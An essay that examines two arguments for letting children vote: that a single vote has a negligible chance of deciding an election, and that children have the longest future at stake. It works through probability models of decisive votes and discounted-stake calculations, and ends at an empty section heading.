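# Votes for Children: What a Single Vote Is Worth and Who Has a Stake in the Future

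## The question and who is now left out

The voting age is the age at which citizens can first vote. It is 18 in most of the wealthy democracies in the OECD, according to the OECD's *Reviewing minimum age requirements to vote and run as candidate in elections*. It used to be higher. The United States lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1971 because the army was drafting men who were too young to vote, and Australia followed in 1973, partly for the same reason, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Lowering the voting age*. Several countries have since lowered it to 16, and a few writers would lower it to 12 or 6, or abolish it.

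Most people object to letting children vote because they think children would vote badly. Two common arguments in favor are that a single vote can do very little and that children will live for a long time with what voters decide.

### The two arguments

The one-vote argument starts from the size of modern elections.

1. In an election with many voters, one ballot almost never changes who wins.
2. A ballot that does not change who wins harms nobody, however foolish the choice on it.
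3. The harm to expect from one child's ill-judged vote is therefore very small: it is the damage a bad result would do, multiplied by the tiny chance that her ballot brings that result about.
4. A harm that small is not a good enough reason to refuse someone the right to vote.

Conclusion: the risk that a child will vote badly is not a good enough reason to refuse her the vote.

*Discuss*, a 2009 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proposed giving the vote to any citizen who either reaches a set age or passes a civics test, which he compared to the test for new drivers. A reader who signed as harrison, playing devil's advocate, objected that one untrained driver can cause tens of injuries and deaths, whereas one untrained voter is "just too unlikely to affect the outcome of an election". Harrison wanted to defend a simple all-or-nothing rule against the test. But anyone who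 accepts this premise, which is central to the question of children's votes, appears to give up the most common reason for keeping children from voting.

Two steps in the argument are open to doubt. Premise 3 holds only if the chance of deciding the election is small even relative to the number of people a bad result would hurt, which in a national election is everybody. The conclusion is also about a single child's vote, whereas the proposals are to give the vote to many children.

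The future argument has nothing to do with the odds.

1. Political decisions have effects that last for decades.
2. Children will live with those effects for longer than most of the adults who now vote.
3. So children have, on the whole, more at stake in those decisions than adults do.
4. People with something at stake in a decision have a claim to a say in it.

Conclusion: children have a claim to vote.

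The British government uses this argument for its current plan to lower the voting age. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), it is only fair that younger people can vote, because present decisions "will have an enduring impact on their entire lives". Aaronson starts from the same point but argues from results rather than fairness. He expects children to care more than adults about the distant future, since they will one day run the planet, and he thinks their votes would correct the short-sightedness of politics. The government's argument could hold even if Aaronson's fails, because children might have a fair claim to vote and still vote for short-term benefits.

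The two arguments also address different questions. The one-vote argument is a reply to someone who asks what harm it would do to let a child vote. If it works, it only removes an objection. A tourist's vote would almost never change a result either, and nobody takes that as a reason to let tourists vote. If a child's vote has too little effect to do harm, it also has too little effect to do the child much good.

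The future argument gives a reason for children to have a vote, but it leaves open whether they would use it well. A newborn has the longest future of anyone but cannot fill in a ballot. So someone can accept the future argument and still reject the argument that children would vote well, and anyone who wants children to vote needs to defend both.

### Terms

The *franchise* is the right to vote, and to *enfranchise* a group is to give it that right. For example, the United States enfranchised 18-to-20-year-olds in 1971.

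A *decisive vote*, which much of the literature calls "pivotal", is one that changes who wins. If a five-member committee has split two against two, the fifth member's vote is decisive, but no single vote is decisive in an election won by 4,000 votes.

A person's *stake* in a vote is how much better or worse off she would be under one outcome than under another. When a town votes on closing its only primary school, a six-year-old pupil has a large stake and a retired neighbour may have almost none. Having a long life ahead does not by itself give someone a large stake. If two candidates would run the schools identically, neither a ten-year-old girl nor a ninety-year-old man has a stake in that part of the choice.

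*Competence* is a voter's ability to pick the option that serves the aims she votes for. Mathematical models express it as a probability, so a voter who picks the better of two options six times in ten has a competence of 0.6, and one who tosses a coin has 0.5. Someone who wants lower taxes makes a mistake by voting for a candidate who will raise them, but wanting higher taxes is not a mistake in this sense.

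*Voting weight* is the number of votes a person's ballot counts for. In a public election, every voter's weight is normally one. At a company's annual meeting, a shareholder with 500 shares typically has 500 times the weight of a shareholder with one.

### Four proposals

People who say they want votes for children can mean four quite different things.

The most modest proposal is to lower the voting age, usually to 16 and sometimes to 14. As now, people would get a full vote at that age and none before it. Aaronson suggested 12 or 14, though he preferred his civics test. The British political scientist David Runciman would lower the voting age to six, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should We Lower the Voting Age to Six?* treats the idea with more respect than most readers might expect. Even then, children under six would have no vote.

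Outside the Beltway's *Universal Childhood Suffrage* quotes the writer Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry, who would abolish the minimum voting age and let children vote "when they decide they want the vote". No official would have to judge when a child is ready, because the child would decide by turning up to vote.

A third idea is to give children a fraction of a vote that grows with age. In 2004 the California state senator John Vasconcellos proposed a quarter of a vote at 14, half a vote at 16 and a full vote at 18, in state elections only. He said he would have preferred a full vote at 16 but doubted that the legislature would agree. The proposal died in committee that August. Opponents complained that it broke the principle of one person, one vote, and the legislature's lawyers warned that a court would probably demand a compelling reason for the unequal weights.

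The last proposal is proxy voting for children, in which an adult, usually a parent, casts the child's vote. Many people call it Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who proposed it in 1986. The American law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) give its fullest recent defence in *Give Parents the Vote*. They think an eight-year-old is plainly incompetent to vote, so they want her parents to have an extra ballot. They explicitly reject letting children vote from birth.

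These proposals are easy to confuse. Micah (2003), in *Give children the right to vote?*, described a German movement for a constitutional amendment that would give children the vote "from birth", although their parents would have cast those votes. A commenter on Aaronson's post combined two of the ideas into a single vote that passes gradually from the parents to the child between the ages of eight and 18, so that a 13-year-old would hold half of it and each of two parents a quarter. Supporters of one proposal can also firmly oppose another. The law professor Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, supported votes for teenagers but opposed extra votes for parents, on the ground that every voter is entitled to an equal vote.

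The differences come out in the arithmetic of a single household. Suppose two parents have children aged 16, 14 and five.

| Rule | Votes the parents cast | Votes the children cast | Household total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at 18 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Voting at 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| No minimum age | 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Part-votes on the California scale | 2 | ¾ | 2¾ |
| Parents vote for their children | 5 | 0 | 5 |

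Abolishing the age limit and letting parents vote for their children can both give the household five votes. Without an age limit, five people hold those votes and may disagree, whereas under parental voting the two parents hold them all. The one-vote argument is about the mistakes children would make, so it doesn't apply to a scheme in which no child casts a ballot. The future argument applies to all four schemes, since a parent could in principle vote with her child's later life in mind, though whether parents would do so is a separate question.

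### How many people, and where

The effect of giving children votes depends on how many children a country has. Using 2020 census figures, Kleinfeld and Sachs count 73.15 million people under 18 in the United States, of whom about 1.95 million are not citizens. The other 71.2 million make up 23 percent of all American citizens, enough to elect 102 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives. They outnumber the people whom American states bar from voting because of a serious criminal conviction by roughly sixteen to one, though reformers have paid far more attention to the latter group. The 71.2 million include babies, so the figure overstates how many new voters would turn out if the age limit were abolished. It is close to the number of votes that parent voting would add, since parents would vote on behalf of even their youngest children.

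The U.S. Constitution counts children in the population totals that determine each state's seats in the House and its votes for president, so a state with many children gains power that its adults exercise. Kleinfeld and Sachs put children and the parents who live with them at about 42 percent of the population, but those parents at only a quarter of the adults. In their view, the present rule lets a politician ignore the children and weigh only the parents' votes against everyone else's.

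Lowering the voting age to 16 would change the electorate much less than giving all children the vote. The United Kingdom has about 1.6 million people aged 16 and 17, against 48 million who were eligible to vote in the last general election, according to WORLD's *By the Numbers*, or about one new voter for every thirty existing ones. Sixteen of the eighteen birth years now below the voting age would still be left out, so these figures are little help in estimating what full enfranchisement of children would do there.

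People under 18 can already vote in a fair number of places. *Votes at 16?*, by Huebner and Sanhueza Petrarca, lists seven countries where 16-year-olds vote in all elections: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Malta and Nicaragua. The voting age is 17 in Greece, according to the Youth Wiki's *Age for voting and for standing as a candidate in national elections* (2025), and UNICEF's *Should children vote?* lists Indonesia and Timor-Leste, among others, as countries with an age below 18. Elsewhere the lower age covers only some elections, including European Parliament elections in Belgium and Germany, devolved parliament and local council elections in Scotland and Wales, and city elections in a few American towns, starting with Takoma Park, Maryland, in 2013. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a minimum age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to freedom from age discrimination,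 but the government that took office after the 2023 election refused to change it. In Britain the government's Representation of the People Bill would lower the age to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14. The bill has passed the House of Commons, and on 1 December 2026 it was still in committee in the House of Lords, with sittings listed up to 16 December, according to the UK Parliament's record for the *Representation of the People Bill*. Some members of the Lords have proposed amendments that would keep the age at 18 for the Commons, set it at 17, or require a referendum.

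## The argument that one vote is worth too little for a child's errors to matter

The one-vote argument mostly comes up in passing, during disputes about other topics. In a dispute on Aaronson's blog about his civics test, harrison argued that the state has a good reason to test drivers but hardly any to test voters. An age limit is also a crude test, so the same reasoning counts against it.

Aaronson also thought a single ballot could do little. Another reader, Jadagul, was amused that he had started with the vote, and would rather have given children due process, jury trials or free speech. Aaronson answered that he "couldn't agree more" and that voting is "mostly a symbolic right".

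The idea is much older than the blog. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) traces it to the French mathematician Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that in an election with a great many voters "each voter's influence is very small", and to Hegel, who thought in 1821 that a single vote had no significance in a large electorate. The American philosopher Jason Brennan estimates in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that someone who backs the better side in an ordinary election can expect to do far less than a millionth of a penny's worth of good. Brennan was arguing that adults waste their time if they vote to change the result. But if a good vote does that little good, a bad one does equally little harm, so a child's mistake would do no measurable harm.

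The logician Rohit Parikh comes closest to working the argument out in *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025), where he considers what happens when people vote who have no right to. He imagines a department meeting at which the chairman wants the common room to serve tea and no coffee. One colleague agrees with him and three do not, so he brings three friends, passes them off as members of the department and wins by five votes to three. Two friends would have been enough. In a group that small, a few extra ballots can easily change the result.

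For a national election, Parikh reaches the opposite result. He multiplies the harm to society if the worse option wins by the chance that one intruder's ballot makes it win. He concludes that the expected harm is "actually very very small", though he adds that the case of several intruders is different.

He does not offer this as an argument for letting children vote. He assumes that an unentitled vote does society some harm, because otherwise "why not allow everyone, even children, to vote?" But the fact that the law now excludes children doesn't show that their votes would do harm. His multiplication is still the right one for premise 3 of the one-vote argument, and it depends on the chance that one ballot decides an election.

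### If every voter tosses a coin

The simplest way to estimate that chance is to assume that every other voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Suppose there are two candidates and an even number N of other voters. An extra ballot can change the winner only if the others split exactly in half.

With four other voters, the coins can fall in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways. Six of those are two-two splits, so the chance of a tie is 6/16, or 37.5 percent. For any N, the chance is the number of ways to choose half of the voters, divided by the number of ways in which all the coins can fall:

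P(tie) = C(N, N/2) / 2^N, where C(N, N/2) = N! / ((N/2)! × (N/2)!)

Stirling's approximation for large factorials, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, reduces this to

P(tie) ≈ √(2 / (πN))

For four voters, the approximation gives a 40 percent chance of a tie, which is already close to the exact figure. For a million voters, it gives about 1 in 1,250. The chance falls with the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters make a tie only ten times less likely.

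Breaking a tie is also worth less than it seems. The philosopher Zach Barnett points out that if the extra voter had stayed at home, the tie would have gone to a coin toss or something like it, and her candidate would have won half the time anyway. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, therefore counts an added vote as half a decisive one. Switching a vote from one side to the other has the full effect, because it turns a certain win for one candidate into a certain win for the other. When N is odd, the extra ballot makes a tie instead of breaking one, and the sums come out the same. (Barnett gives 1 in 1,250 as the chance of a tie among 500,000 voters. That is the figure for a million, and for 500,000 it is about 1 in 886.)

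Parikh also uses coin tosses, but his calculation contains two mistakes. He quotes NPR's report that in 2020 about 44,000 votes in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin separated Joe Biden and Donald Trump from a tie in the Electoral College, the body of state delegates that formally elects the president. He then asks how likely those 44,000 votes were to divide evenly. But 44,000 was Biden's combined lead in the three states. N has to be the number of people who voted there, which was more than 11 million.

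The other mistake is in the formula. Parikh gives the chance of an even split as 22,000! × 22,000! / 44,000!, which he calculates is smaller than 0.75 to the power of 11,000, a decimal with more than 1,300 zeros after the point. His fraction equals 1/C(44,000, 22,000), which is the chance of guessing exactly who voted which way among 44,000 people who split evenly. The chance that they split evenly is C(44,000, 22,000)/2^44,000, or about 1 in 263. If h is the damage that a bad government does to a whole country, h/263 is a great deal of harm, and so is half of that. Parikh's conclusion may still be right, but his calculation doesn't support it.

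The coin-toss model behaves very strangely once the coins are even slightly unfair. Suppose each of the million voters has a 51 percent chance of choosing candidate A and a 49 percent chance of choosing candidate B. The chance of a tie becomes

P(tie) ≈ √(2 / (πN)) × (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(N/2)

The bracket comes to 0.9996, which is close to 1, but raised to the power of 500,000 it is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The chance of a tie falls from 1 in 1,250 to about 10⁻⁹⁰. Brennan's numbers come from this version of the model. He took the 122 million voters of the 2004 presidential election, assumed each had a 50.5 percent chance of voting for one of two candidates, and got a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹.

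The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has spent years estimating these chances, calls people who believe such figures the "p = 10^-90 crowd". In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) remarks that they tend not to be great admirers of democracy, so it suits them to suppose that votes don't matter.

### If nobody knows how the vote will split

The model goes wrong because it treats the 51 percent as known. If a million people tossed coins with a 51 percent bias, candidate A's share would land between 50.9 and 51.1 percent about nineteen times in twenty. No pollster can forecast an election that closely. Barnett applies the same test to Brennan's example, in which the trailing candidate is only a point behind, and finds that this candidate is about as likely to win as a one-in-a-million event is to happen 442 times in a row.

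Elections have also produced results that the model practically rules out. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) describes the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted and control of the upper house came down to a single vote in one district, Nunawading.

Social choice theorists often use the fair-coin model under the name "impartial culture", though critics have long called it unrealistic, as Xia (2020) acknowledges in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* A better model starts from a forecast that allows for error. The forecast can be drawn as a curve over candidate A's possible vote shares, higher where a share is more likely. Let f be the curve's height at exactly one half. With N other voters, the possible shares are 1/N apart, so the chance that the others split evenly is about f/N. Switching one vote therefore changes A's chance of winning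 by about f/N, and adding one vote changes it by about f/(2N).

Here is the case of a million voters in full. The forecast is 51 percent for A, with a standard deviation of 2 points, which means that the true share will fall between 49 and 53 about two times in three. If the curve has the usual bell shape, its height at one half is

f = 1 / (0.02 × √(2π)) × e^(−0.125) ≈ 17.6

The chance of a tie is about 1 in 57,000, and the chance that an added vote changes the winner is about 1 in 114,000.

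Suppose one candidate would abolish free bus passes for pupils, and a pass is worth $100 to a 14-year-old girl who mixes up the candidates and votes for the wrong one. Compared with staying at home, her mistake costs her $100 ÷ 114,000 on average, which is less than a tenth of a cent. So with realistic numbers, premise 3 of the one-vote argument holds as far as her own interests go. The calculation leaves out the loss to everyone else who rides the bus.

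The two models give very different results as the race becomes less close. These are the chances that a million other voters tie:

| Forecast share for A | Every voter leans exactly that way | Forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 51% | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1 in 57,000 |
| 53% | below 10⁻⁷⁸⁶ | 1 in 154,000 |
| 55% | below 10⁻²¹⁸⁵ | 1 in 1.1 million |

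The coin-toss model makes a tie forty times too likely when the candidates are exactly even and far too unlikely otherwise. With an uncertain forecast, the chance of a tie falls gradually as the expected margin grows. Economists who study turnout use a similar rule of thumb. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (Raeisi Sarkandiz, 2025) gives the chance of being decisive in a close election as roughly 10 divided by the number of voters, and the example above comes to 8.8 divided by the number of voters. In his theory of why people vote, the economist Myatt also assumes that nobody knows beforehand how popular the candidates are.

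A reader of Gelman's blog named Daniel complained that the formula only hands back whatever forecast one puts into it. He is right that f is a judgment, and someone who is certain of a landslide can make it as small as she likes. Ord's contribution is a floor that needs much less judgment. He assumes only that the forecast curve has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50 percent, so on at least one side the curve never falls as it approaches the middle. The whole of that side contains at least the underdog's chance of winning, spread over N/2 possible results, and the result in the middle is at least as likely as the average one. So the chance of a tie is at least

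2 × (underdog's chance of winning) / N

In the million-voter example the underdog wins about 31 percent of the time, so the floor is about 1 in 1.6 million. Barnett also assumes that a favorite who loses will come within ten points at least half the time. In United States Senate races between 2010 and 2018, the favorite came that close in eleven of the twelve upsets he found. This assumption raises the floor fivefold, to about 1 in 325,000. If the underdog has no real chance, both floors drop towards zero. Gelman himself thinks the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below 1 in 20 million.

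### Estimates for real elections

Statisticians have made such forecasts for American presidential elections, where the calculation has an extra step. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to one candidate, so a voter can decide the presidency only if her state ties and the national result is close enough for its electoral votes to matter. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, simulated the result 10,000 times from state polls and multiplied the two probabilities for each state. They allowed polling errors to be correlated across states, since a candidate who does better than expected in one state usually does so elsewhere.

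They found an 18 percent chance that California's 55 electoral votes would be needed, but only a 1 in 100 million chance that California would tie if they were needed. For New Hampshire the figures were under 1 percent and 1 in 70,000. A single vote had the best chance of deciding the presidency in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million, and the national average was 1 in 60 million. For a voter with $100 of her own at stake, the average chance is worth about a six-thousandth of a cent.

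Their calculations also show that the most extreme figures depend heavily on the choice of probability curve. In the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly for Democrats, an ordinary bell curve gave a chance of 5 in 10⁸⁵, while a curve that leaves more room for unforeseen shocks gave 2 in 10¹². In closely fought Ohio, the same change barely moved the estimate.

Gelman (2016) estimated better odds for some voters eight years later. For the 2016 election, he put the chance of casting the deciding vote at 1 in a million for voters at the top of his list, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and 1 in 5 million in Maine. He told people in Wyoming and Maryland to forget about making a difference in the Electoral College.

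Some people doubt that any vote could be decisive in an election of that size. An academic writing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) called the idea artificial, because counts contain errors and a very close result would end up in court. Gelman and colleagues reply that this makes almost no difference to the estimate, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose that lawyers and recounts can overturn any lead of up to 500 votes, and that within this range each extra vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by a thousandth. A single vote then never decides the election on its own, but it has a thousandth of the effect in about a thousand times as many elections, so its expected effect is the same.

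Local elections are different, and they are where American cities have tried lower voting ages. Culver City's *Measure VY* would have let 16- and 17-year-olds vote, but only in elections for the city council and the school board. Voters in Culver City, a small city in Los Angeles County, rejected the measure in November 2022. Ballotpedia reports a certified count of 8,293 in favor and 8,309 against, a margin of 16 votes out of 16,602. At one stage of the counting, the measure was only three votes short.

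No single vote decided the result in Culver City. Changing it would have taken nine opponents switching sides or 17 more supporters turning out. But the one-vote argument is about the chance, before the count, that a vote will change the result. If a forecaster had expected an even split with a standard deviation of 4 points, an added vote would have had about a 1 in 3,300 chance of doing so, which is small but more than thirty times the chance in the million-voter example. The one-vote argument is weakest in elections like this one, and several American cities have opened such elections to 16-year-olds.

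### A vote too weak to harm is too weak to protect

Jadagul doubted on Aaronson's blog that the vote would do children much good, arguing that they will always be a small minority and so "can't really protect their own rights through the vote".

The formula for an added vote ties the good it can do to the harm. Let c be the girl's competence, meaning her chance of picking the candidate who would keep the bus passes, and let S be the $100 she has at stake. She helps herself with probability c and hurts herself with probability 1 − c, so voting is worth, on average,

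(2c − 1) × S × f/(2N)

If she gets it right six times in ten, she gains about a fiftieth of a cent by voting. If she gets it right only four times in ten, she loses the same amount. A bigger electorate shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion without turning one into the other. So we can't conclude from the tiny chance of deciding the election that she is better off with a vote. That depends on whether c is above one half, which is the question the one-vote argument was supposed to avoid.

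Supporters of children's voting can answer that a vote is worth having for reasons unconnected with who wins. If having a vote marks a person as a full member of the community, a 14-year-old gets that benefit for certain, while the harm she might do still has to be multiplied by 1 in 114,000. This is the most favorable reading of Aaronson's phrase about a symbolic right, and it does break the symmetry between benefit and harm. But the argument then depends entirely on the vote's symbolic value, so its defenders have to explain why children should have that standing, and the odds of a tie don't help them do that.

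Aaronson also expected the symbol to have practical benefits. He thought that people who can vote "are less likely to be stepped on in other ways", even if this takes decades, and he noted that women won most of their other rights more than forty years after they won the vote. He may well be right, but politicians stop mistreating a group because it has many votes. By Kleinfeld and Sachs's count, children make up 23 percent of American citizens, and no candidate would ignore them if they could all vote. Advocates who rely on that number to protect children have to accept that children's mistakes could add up too.

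### Why adults have little reason to prepare either

The same small chance affects how much effort adults put into their votes. In 1957 the American economist Anthony Downs treated voting as a choice like any other. In the version that Raeisi Sarkandiz sets out, a person gains P × B − C by voting, where P is the chance that her vote is decisive, B is what she gains if her candidate wins, and C is the cost of voting, including the time she spends queuing and finding out about the candidates.

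Downs saw that this gives people little reason to learn about politics. In the million-voter example, suppose a man is about to vote for a candidate whose win would leave him $10,000 worse off, and an hour's reading would correct his mistake. Switching his vote would change the result 1 time in 57,000, so the hour is worth about 18 cents to him. If he spent the same hour reading reviews before buying a car, he would get the whole benefit, because he alone decides which car he buys.

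Downs's reasoning helps advocates of child voting. If adults have almost no incentive to inform themselves, most voters are not careful students of policy, and a 15-year-old who knows little about the candidates may not stand out. But the reasoning doesn't show that children would do as well as adults, who may learn a good deal about politics from working and paying taxes without trying to. Taken literally, it also implies that hardly anyone would vote, yet 16,602 people voted on the Culver City measure. The political scientists Riker and Ordeshook added a term for civic duty to the formula in 1968 to account for this, and people who vote out of duty may read up on the candidates for the same reason.

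Downs's point also weakens Harrison's comparison with driving. A careless driver may kill herself as well as strangers, so she has a strong reason of her own to learn to drive well. A careless voter loses a fraction of a cent, and she won't learn from anything that happens to her afterwards that she chose badly. Millions of other voters are in the same position.

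## The argument that children have the longest future at stake

David Runciman's case for letting six-year-olds vote starts from the age of the electorate. In 2018, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should We Let Children Vote?*, he complained that young people were "massively outnumbered" because the law sets a minimum voting age but no maximum. He wanted to add young voters to balance those over 75, without taking the vote away from the older group.

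Soon after the British general election of December 2019, Runciman told the interviewer Andy Fitch that fewer than one American in twenty was over 65 when Franklin Roosevelt first won the presidency in 1932, and that the figure was now 17 percent. He also said that 62 percent of British voters over 65 chose the Conservatives in the 2019 election and 18 percent chose Labour, while 19 percent of voters aged 18 to 24 chose the Conservatives and 57 percent chose Labour. The older group was larger and more of its members voted, so it won. Runciman expects this to continue, and he calls the young "perennial losers". He thinks this pattern explains why British governments protect the pensions even of wealthy people but don't cancel student debt, and why an ambitious climate program doesn't win elections.

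He first suggested a voting age of six off the cuff, when someone asked him about 16, as he admits in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Should children have the right to vote?* (2023). He kept the proposal because children of that age are at school and can put a cross on a piece of paper. He rejects votes from birth because parents would have to cast them.

He also thinks 16 is too timid, and the arithmetic supports him. Britain has 1.6 million people aged 16 and 17, or 0.8 million in each birth year. Lowering the voting age to six would add twelve birth years, about 9.6 million people, to an electorate of 48 million. The median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by age, would move down the ranking by half the number of newcomers, 4.8 million places or about six years of age. Votes at 16 would lower the median by only one year. Both figures assume that birth years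 are equal in size and that new voters turn out as often as adults, which six-year-olds surely wouldn't. In Germany, where people over 50 made up 60 percent of the electorate at a recent federal election, ZEW Mannheim's *Lowering the Voting Age to 16 Is Not the Silver Bullet* also concludes that votes at 16 would change little if voters care only about their narrow interests.

Runciman told the Bennett Institute that an election with child voters would probably produce a result "not radically different from other elections". That reassures people who fear chaos, but it is awkward for his argument, because the young would keep losing. He replies that newly enfranchised groups value the vote even when it changes little, and that none has ever wanted to give it back. That may be true, but it is an argument about what the vote means to people, and it would apply equally in a country with many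 young voters.

### Foresight, neglect and equality

Aaronson predicts that children would vote with the distant future in mind because he expects them to act in their own interest, much like any other voting bloc. As evidence, he observes that children press their parents to worry about climate change more often than parents press their children.

Runciman made a similar point in 2018, when he warned of leaving politics to people who "can just care about the present". He had changed his mind by the time he spoke to Fitch, and called it "a bad argument" to say that older politicians don't care about the long run. He now thinks the old and the young differ in experience. Someone who has driven for fifty years, for example, finds it harder to give up a car than someone who has never owned one.

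In *Let Them Be Children?*, the philosopher Anca Gheaus (2023) ties the claim to how adults behave. She suggests that children in a fairly just society may have good reason to stay out of politics, since following it takes up free time and may spoil a carefree state of mind that they can't recover later. A child has more to gain from a vote if many adults neglect what they owe to later generations. Her vote could make politicians attend to her interests, and standing up to injustice may be good for her in itself. Gheaus sets out this argument without endorsing any final view, and she limits it to cases where the child has reached a modest level of competence and her taking part is likely to improve policy.

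On this account, a child's claim to a vote depends on how other people behave. If a government passed an excellent climate law, her claim would weaken, but people don't think an adult's claim depends on such things. Gheaus also points out that the worse the injustice, the more of their childhood children may lose to politics.

The political theorist Steven Lecce builds on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 argument that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults must not close off choices she should be free to make when she grows up. Parents would violate this right if they took a girl out of school at ten. Lecce argues that governments can violate it too, by running schools so badly that a child never learns to weigh her options, or by committing so much public money in advance that she has few options left. A vote would give her some power to prevent this.

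Lecce acknowledges the difficulty that Feinberg's right protects abilities a child will have later, whereas voting requires abilities now. He replies, following John Stuart Mill, that people improve their judgment by using it, so children who can vote may become competent sooner. He favors a lower voting age, but not votes for infants. His argument also supports remedies that don't require children to vote, such as better schools or a legal limit on public debt.

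In *Suffrage and Political Equality*, a Cambridge manifesto for children's suffrage, Biddulph, Shuckburgh and Pearse (2026) hardly rely on children's longer future. They base their case on equality and protection. Children have the same moral worth as adults and know their own experience as nobody else can, so both should have the same vote, whether they have 75 years left or five. They argue that the vote would also protect children, because politicians have little reason to look after people who can't vote them out. They cite a United Nations report that 30 percent of British children were living in poverty in 2018, while pensioner poverty had halved over a similar period. This contrast fits their argument, but other changes, such as better workplace pensions, could also have reduced pensioner poverty.

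Harry Pearse argues the same case in The Conversation and does mention the future. He writes that children had no say in Brexit and that adults routinely ignore their worries about the environment, although children will "bear the brunt of both".

### How much larger a child's stake is

The simplest way to measure someone's stake in a decision is to count the years they will live with it. A British girl of eight who lives to 83, which is about the average for women, has 75 years left. A man in his seventies may have 12. If a law makes each of them £100 a year better off for life, she gains £7,500 and he gains £1,200, so her stake is 6.25 times his.

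Economists usually count a distant benefit for less than a present one, because it may never arrive and because people will probably be richer by then. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit of £1 a year for n years is worth

V(n) = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

At a discount rate of 3 percent, V(75) is £29.70 and V(12) is £9.95, so the girl's stake is about three times the man's. The ratio is 4.7 at 1 percent and 2.2 at 5 percent. Some philosophers think a harm should not count for less merely because it comes later, and on their view the ratio is closer to six.

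A discount rate can also represent the chance that a later government will repeal the law. If that chance is 3 percent a year and nothing else reduces the value of later years, the girl's stake is 2.9 times the man's. If the law is certain to lapse after ten years, their stakes are equal, because both will live with it for ten years.

The ratio varies greatly from one issue to another. Suppose the state pension rises by £100 a year and the girl will draw it from the age of 68, unchecked carbon emissions do each of them £1 of damage next year, £2 the year after, and so on, and every pupil gets an extra £100 of schooling a year until the age of 18.

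| Decision | Girl's stake | Man's stake | Ratio, no discount | Ratio at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat gain for life | 75 years | 12 years | 6.25 | 3.0 |
| Higher pension | 15 years, starting in 60 years | 12 years, starting now | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Carbon emissions | damage grows for 75 years | damage grows for 12 years | 36.5 | 12.2 |
| School spending | 10 years | none | no ratio | no ratio |

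With discounting, the man has five times as much at stake in the pension as the girl. Her interests may even be opposed to his, since she would pay taxes for other people's pensions throughout her working life. Her stake in carbon emissions is about twelve times his, because most of the damage comes after his death. He has no direct stake in school spending, though he may have grandchildren in school. A 17-year-old with one year of school left would also have little stake in it, although she may have 66 years to live.

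The sums are invented, and a steeper or flatter rise in climate damage would change the third row. But they show that a long future doesn't give children more at stake in everything a government does, although premise 3 of the future argument might suggest it does. A general election decides all these issues together, and no single ratio describes a child's stake in it.

### Whether older voters already look after the young

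The law professor Ilya Somin, whose Volokh Conspiracy article quotes Runciman, disputes the idea that the old neglect the future. He argues that many old people care about the welfare of their children and grandchildren, whereas six-year-olds have no descendants. He also thinks that people don't vote mainly out of narrow self-interest. In a second Volokh Conspiracy article, published in 2021, he added that surveys consistently show strong support among the elderly for education spending.

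British surveys partly support his view. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Family Matters* (2023), 65 percent of people aged 60 and over wanted more free vocational education and 61 percent wanted more affordable housing in their area, even at the cost of higher taxes. Among people aged 40 to 59, the figures were 60 and 56 percent. Grant, Green and Evans (2025), in *Family Matters*, surveyed more than 4,000 Britons aged 40 and over. Those who thought their younger relatives were struggling for money were more likely to support spending on education, childcare and housing. The researchers attributed this mostly to affection, because fear of having to support those relatives themselves didn't explain the link.

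However, *Between solidarity and self-interest* found that support for extra education spending drops significantly among the elderly, particularly when the question mentions spending limits that would affect them directly. The Resolution Foundation's question didn't test this effect because it asked about higher taxes, which fall on people of all ages. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that most earlier research finds older adults keener on pensions than on schools and childcare.

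Voorintholt, van den Berg and Soetevent (2025) tested the point about grandchildren more directly. *For the Future of Our Grandchildren* followed 6,216 British parents aged 40 to 79 over about six years, during which 562 of them became grandparents. The survey asked how much they agreed that the effects of climate change are too far in the future to worry them. Becoming a grandparent made no difference to their answers. The researchers also found no effect with a second method, which relied on the fact that people whose first child is a girl tend to become grandparents earlier. Somin could answer that these parents already cared about their families' future before they had grandchildren, but in that case the arrival of a grandchild isn't what makes old people far-sighted.

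Age seems to affect environmental views somewhat. The economist Benny Geys told ScienceNordic that ageing from 60 to 72 lowers people's environmental preferences by about 11 percent. Ritchie, in *How big is the generational divide on climate change?*, describes the gap in concern as small and the gap over what to do as slightly bigger. These differences are much smaller than the twelvefold gap in stakes in the carbon example, so most people can't be choosing their views by how many years they have left.

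Runciman has a different answer, which doesn't depend on surveys. Men used to say that husbands took account of their wives' interests when they voted, and Runciman calls the modern version "grand-paternalism", since grandparents often do the voting. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks kind grandparents make a child's vote unnecessary, because women had a claim to vote even if their husbands were considerate. It doesn't show that policy neglects children, which was his original complaint.

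### Having a stake and acting on it

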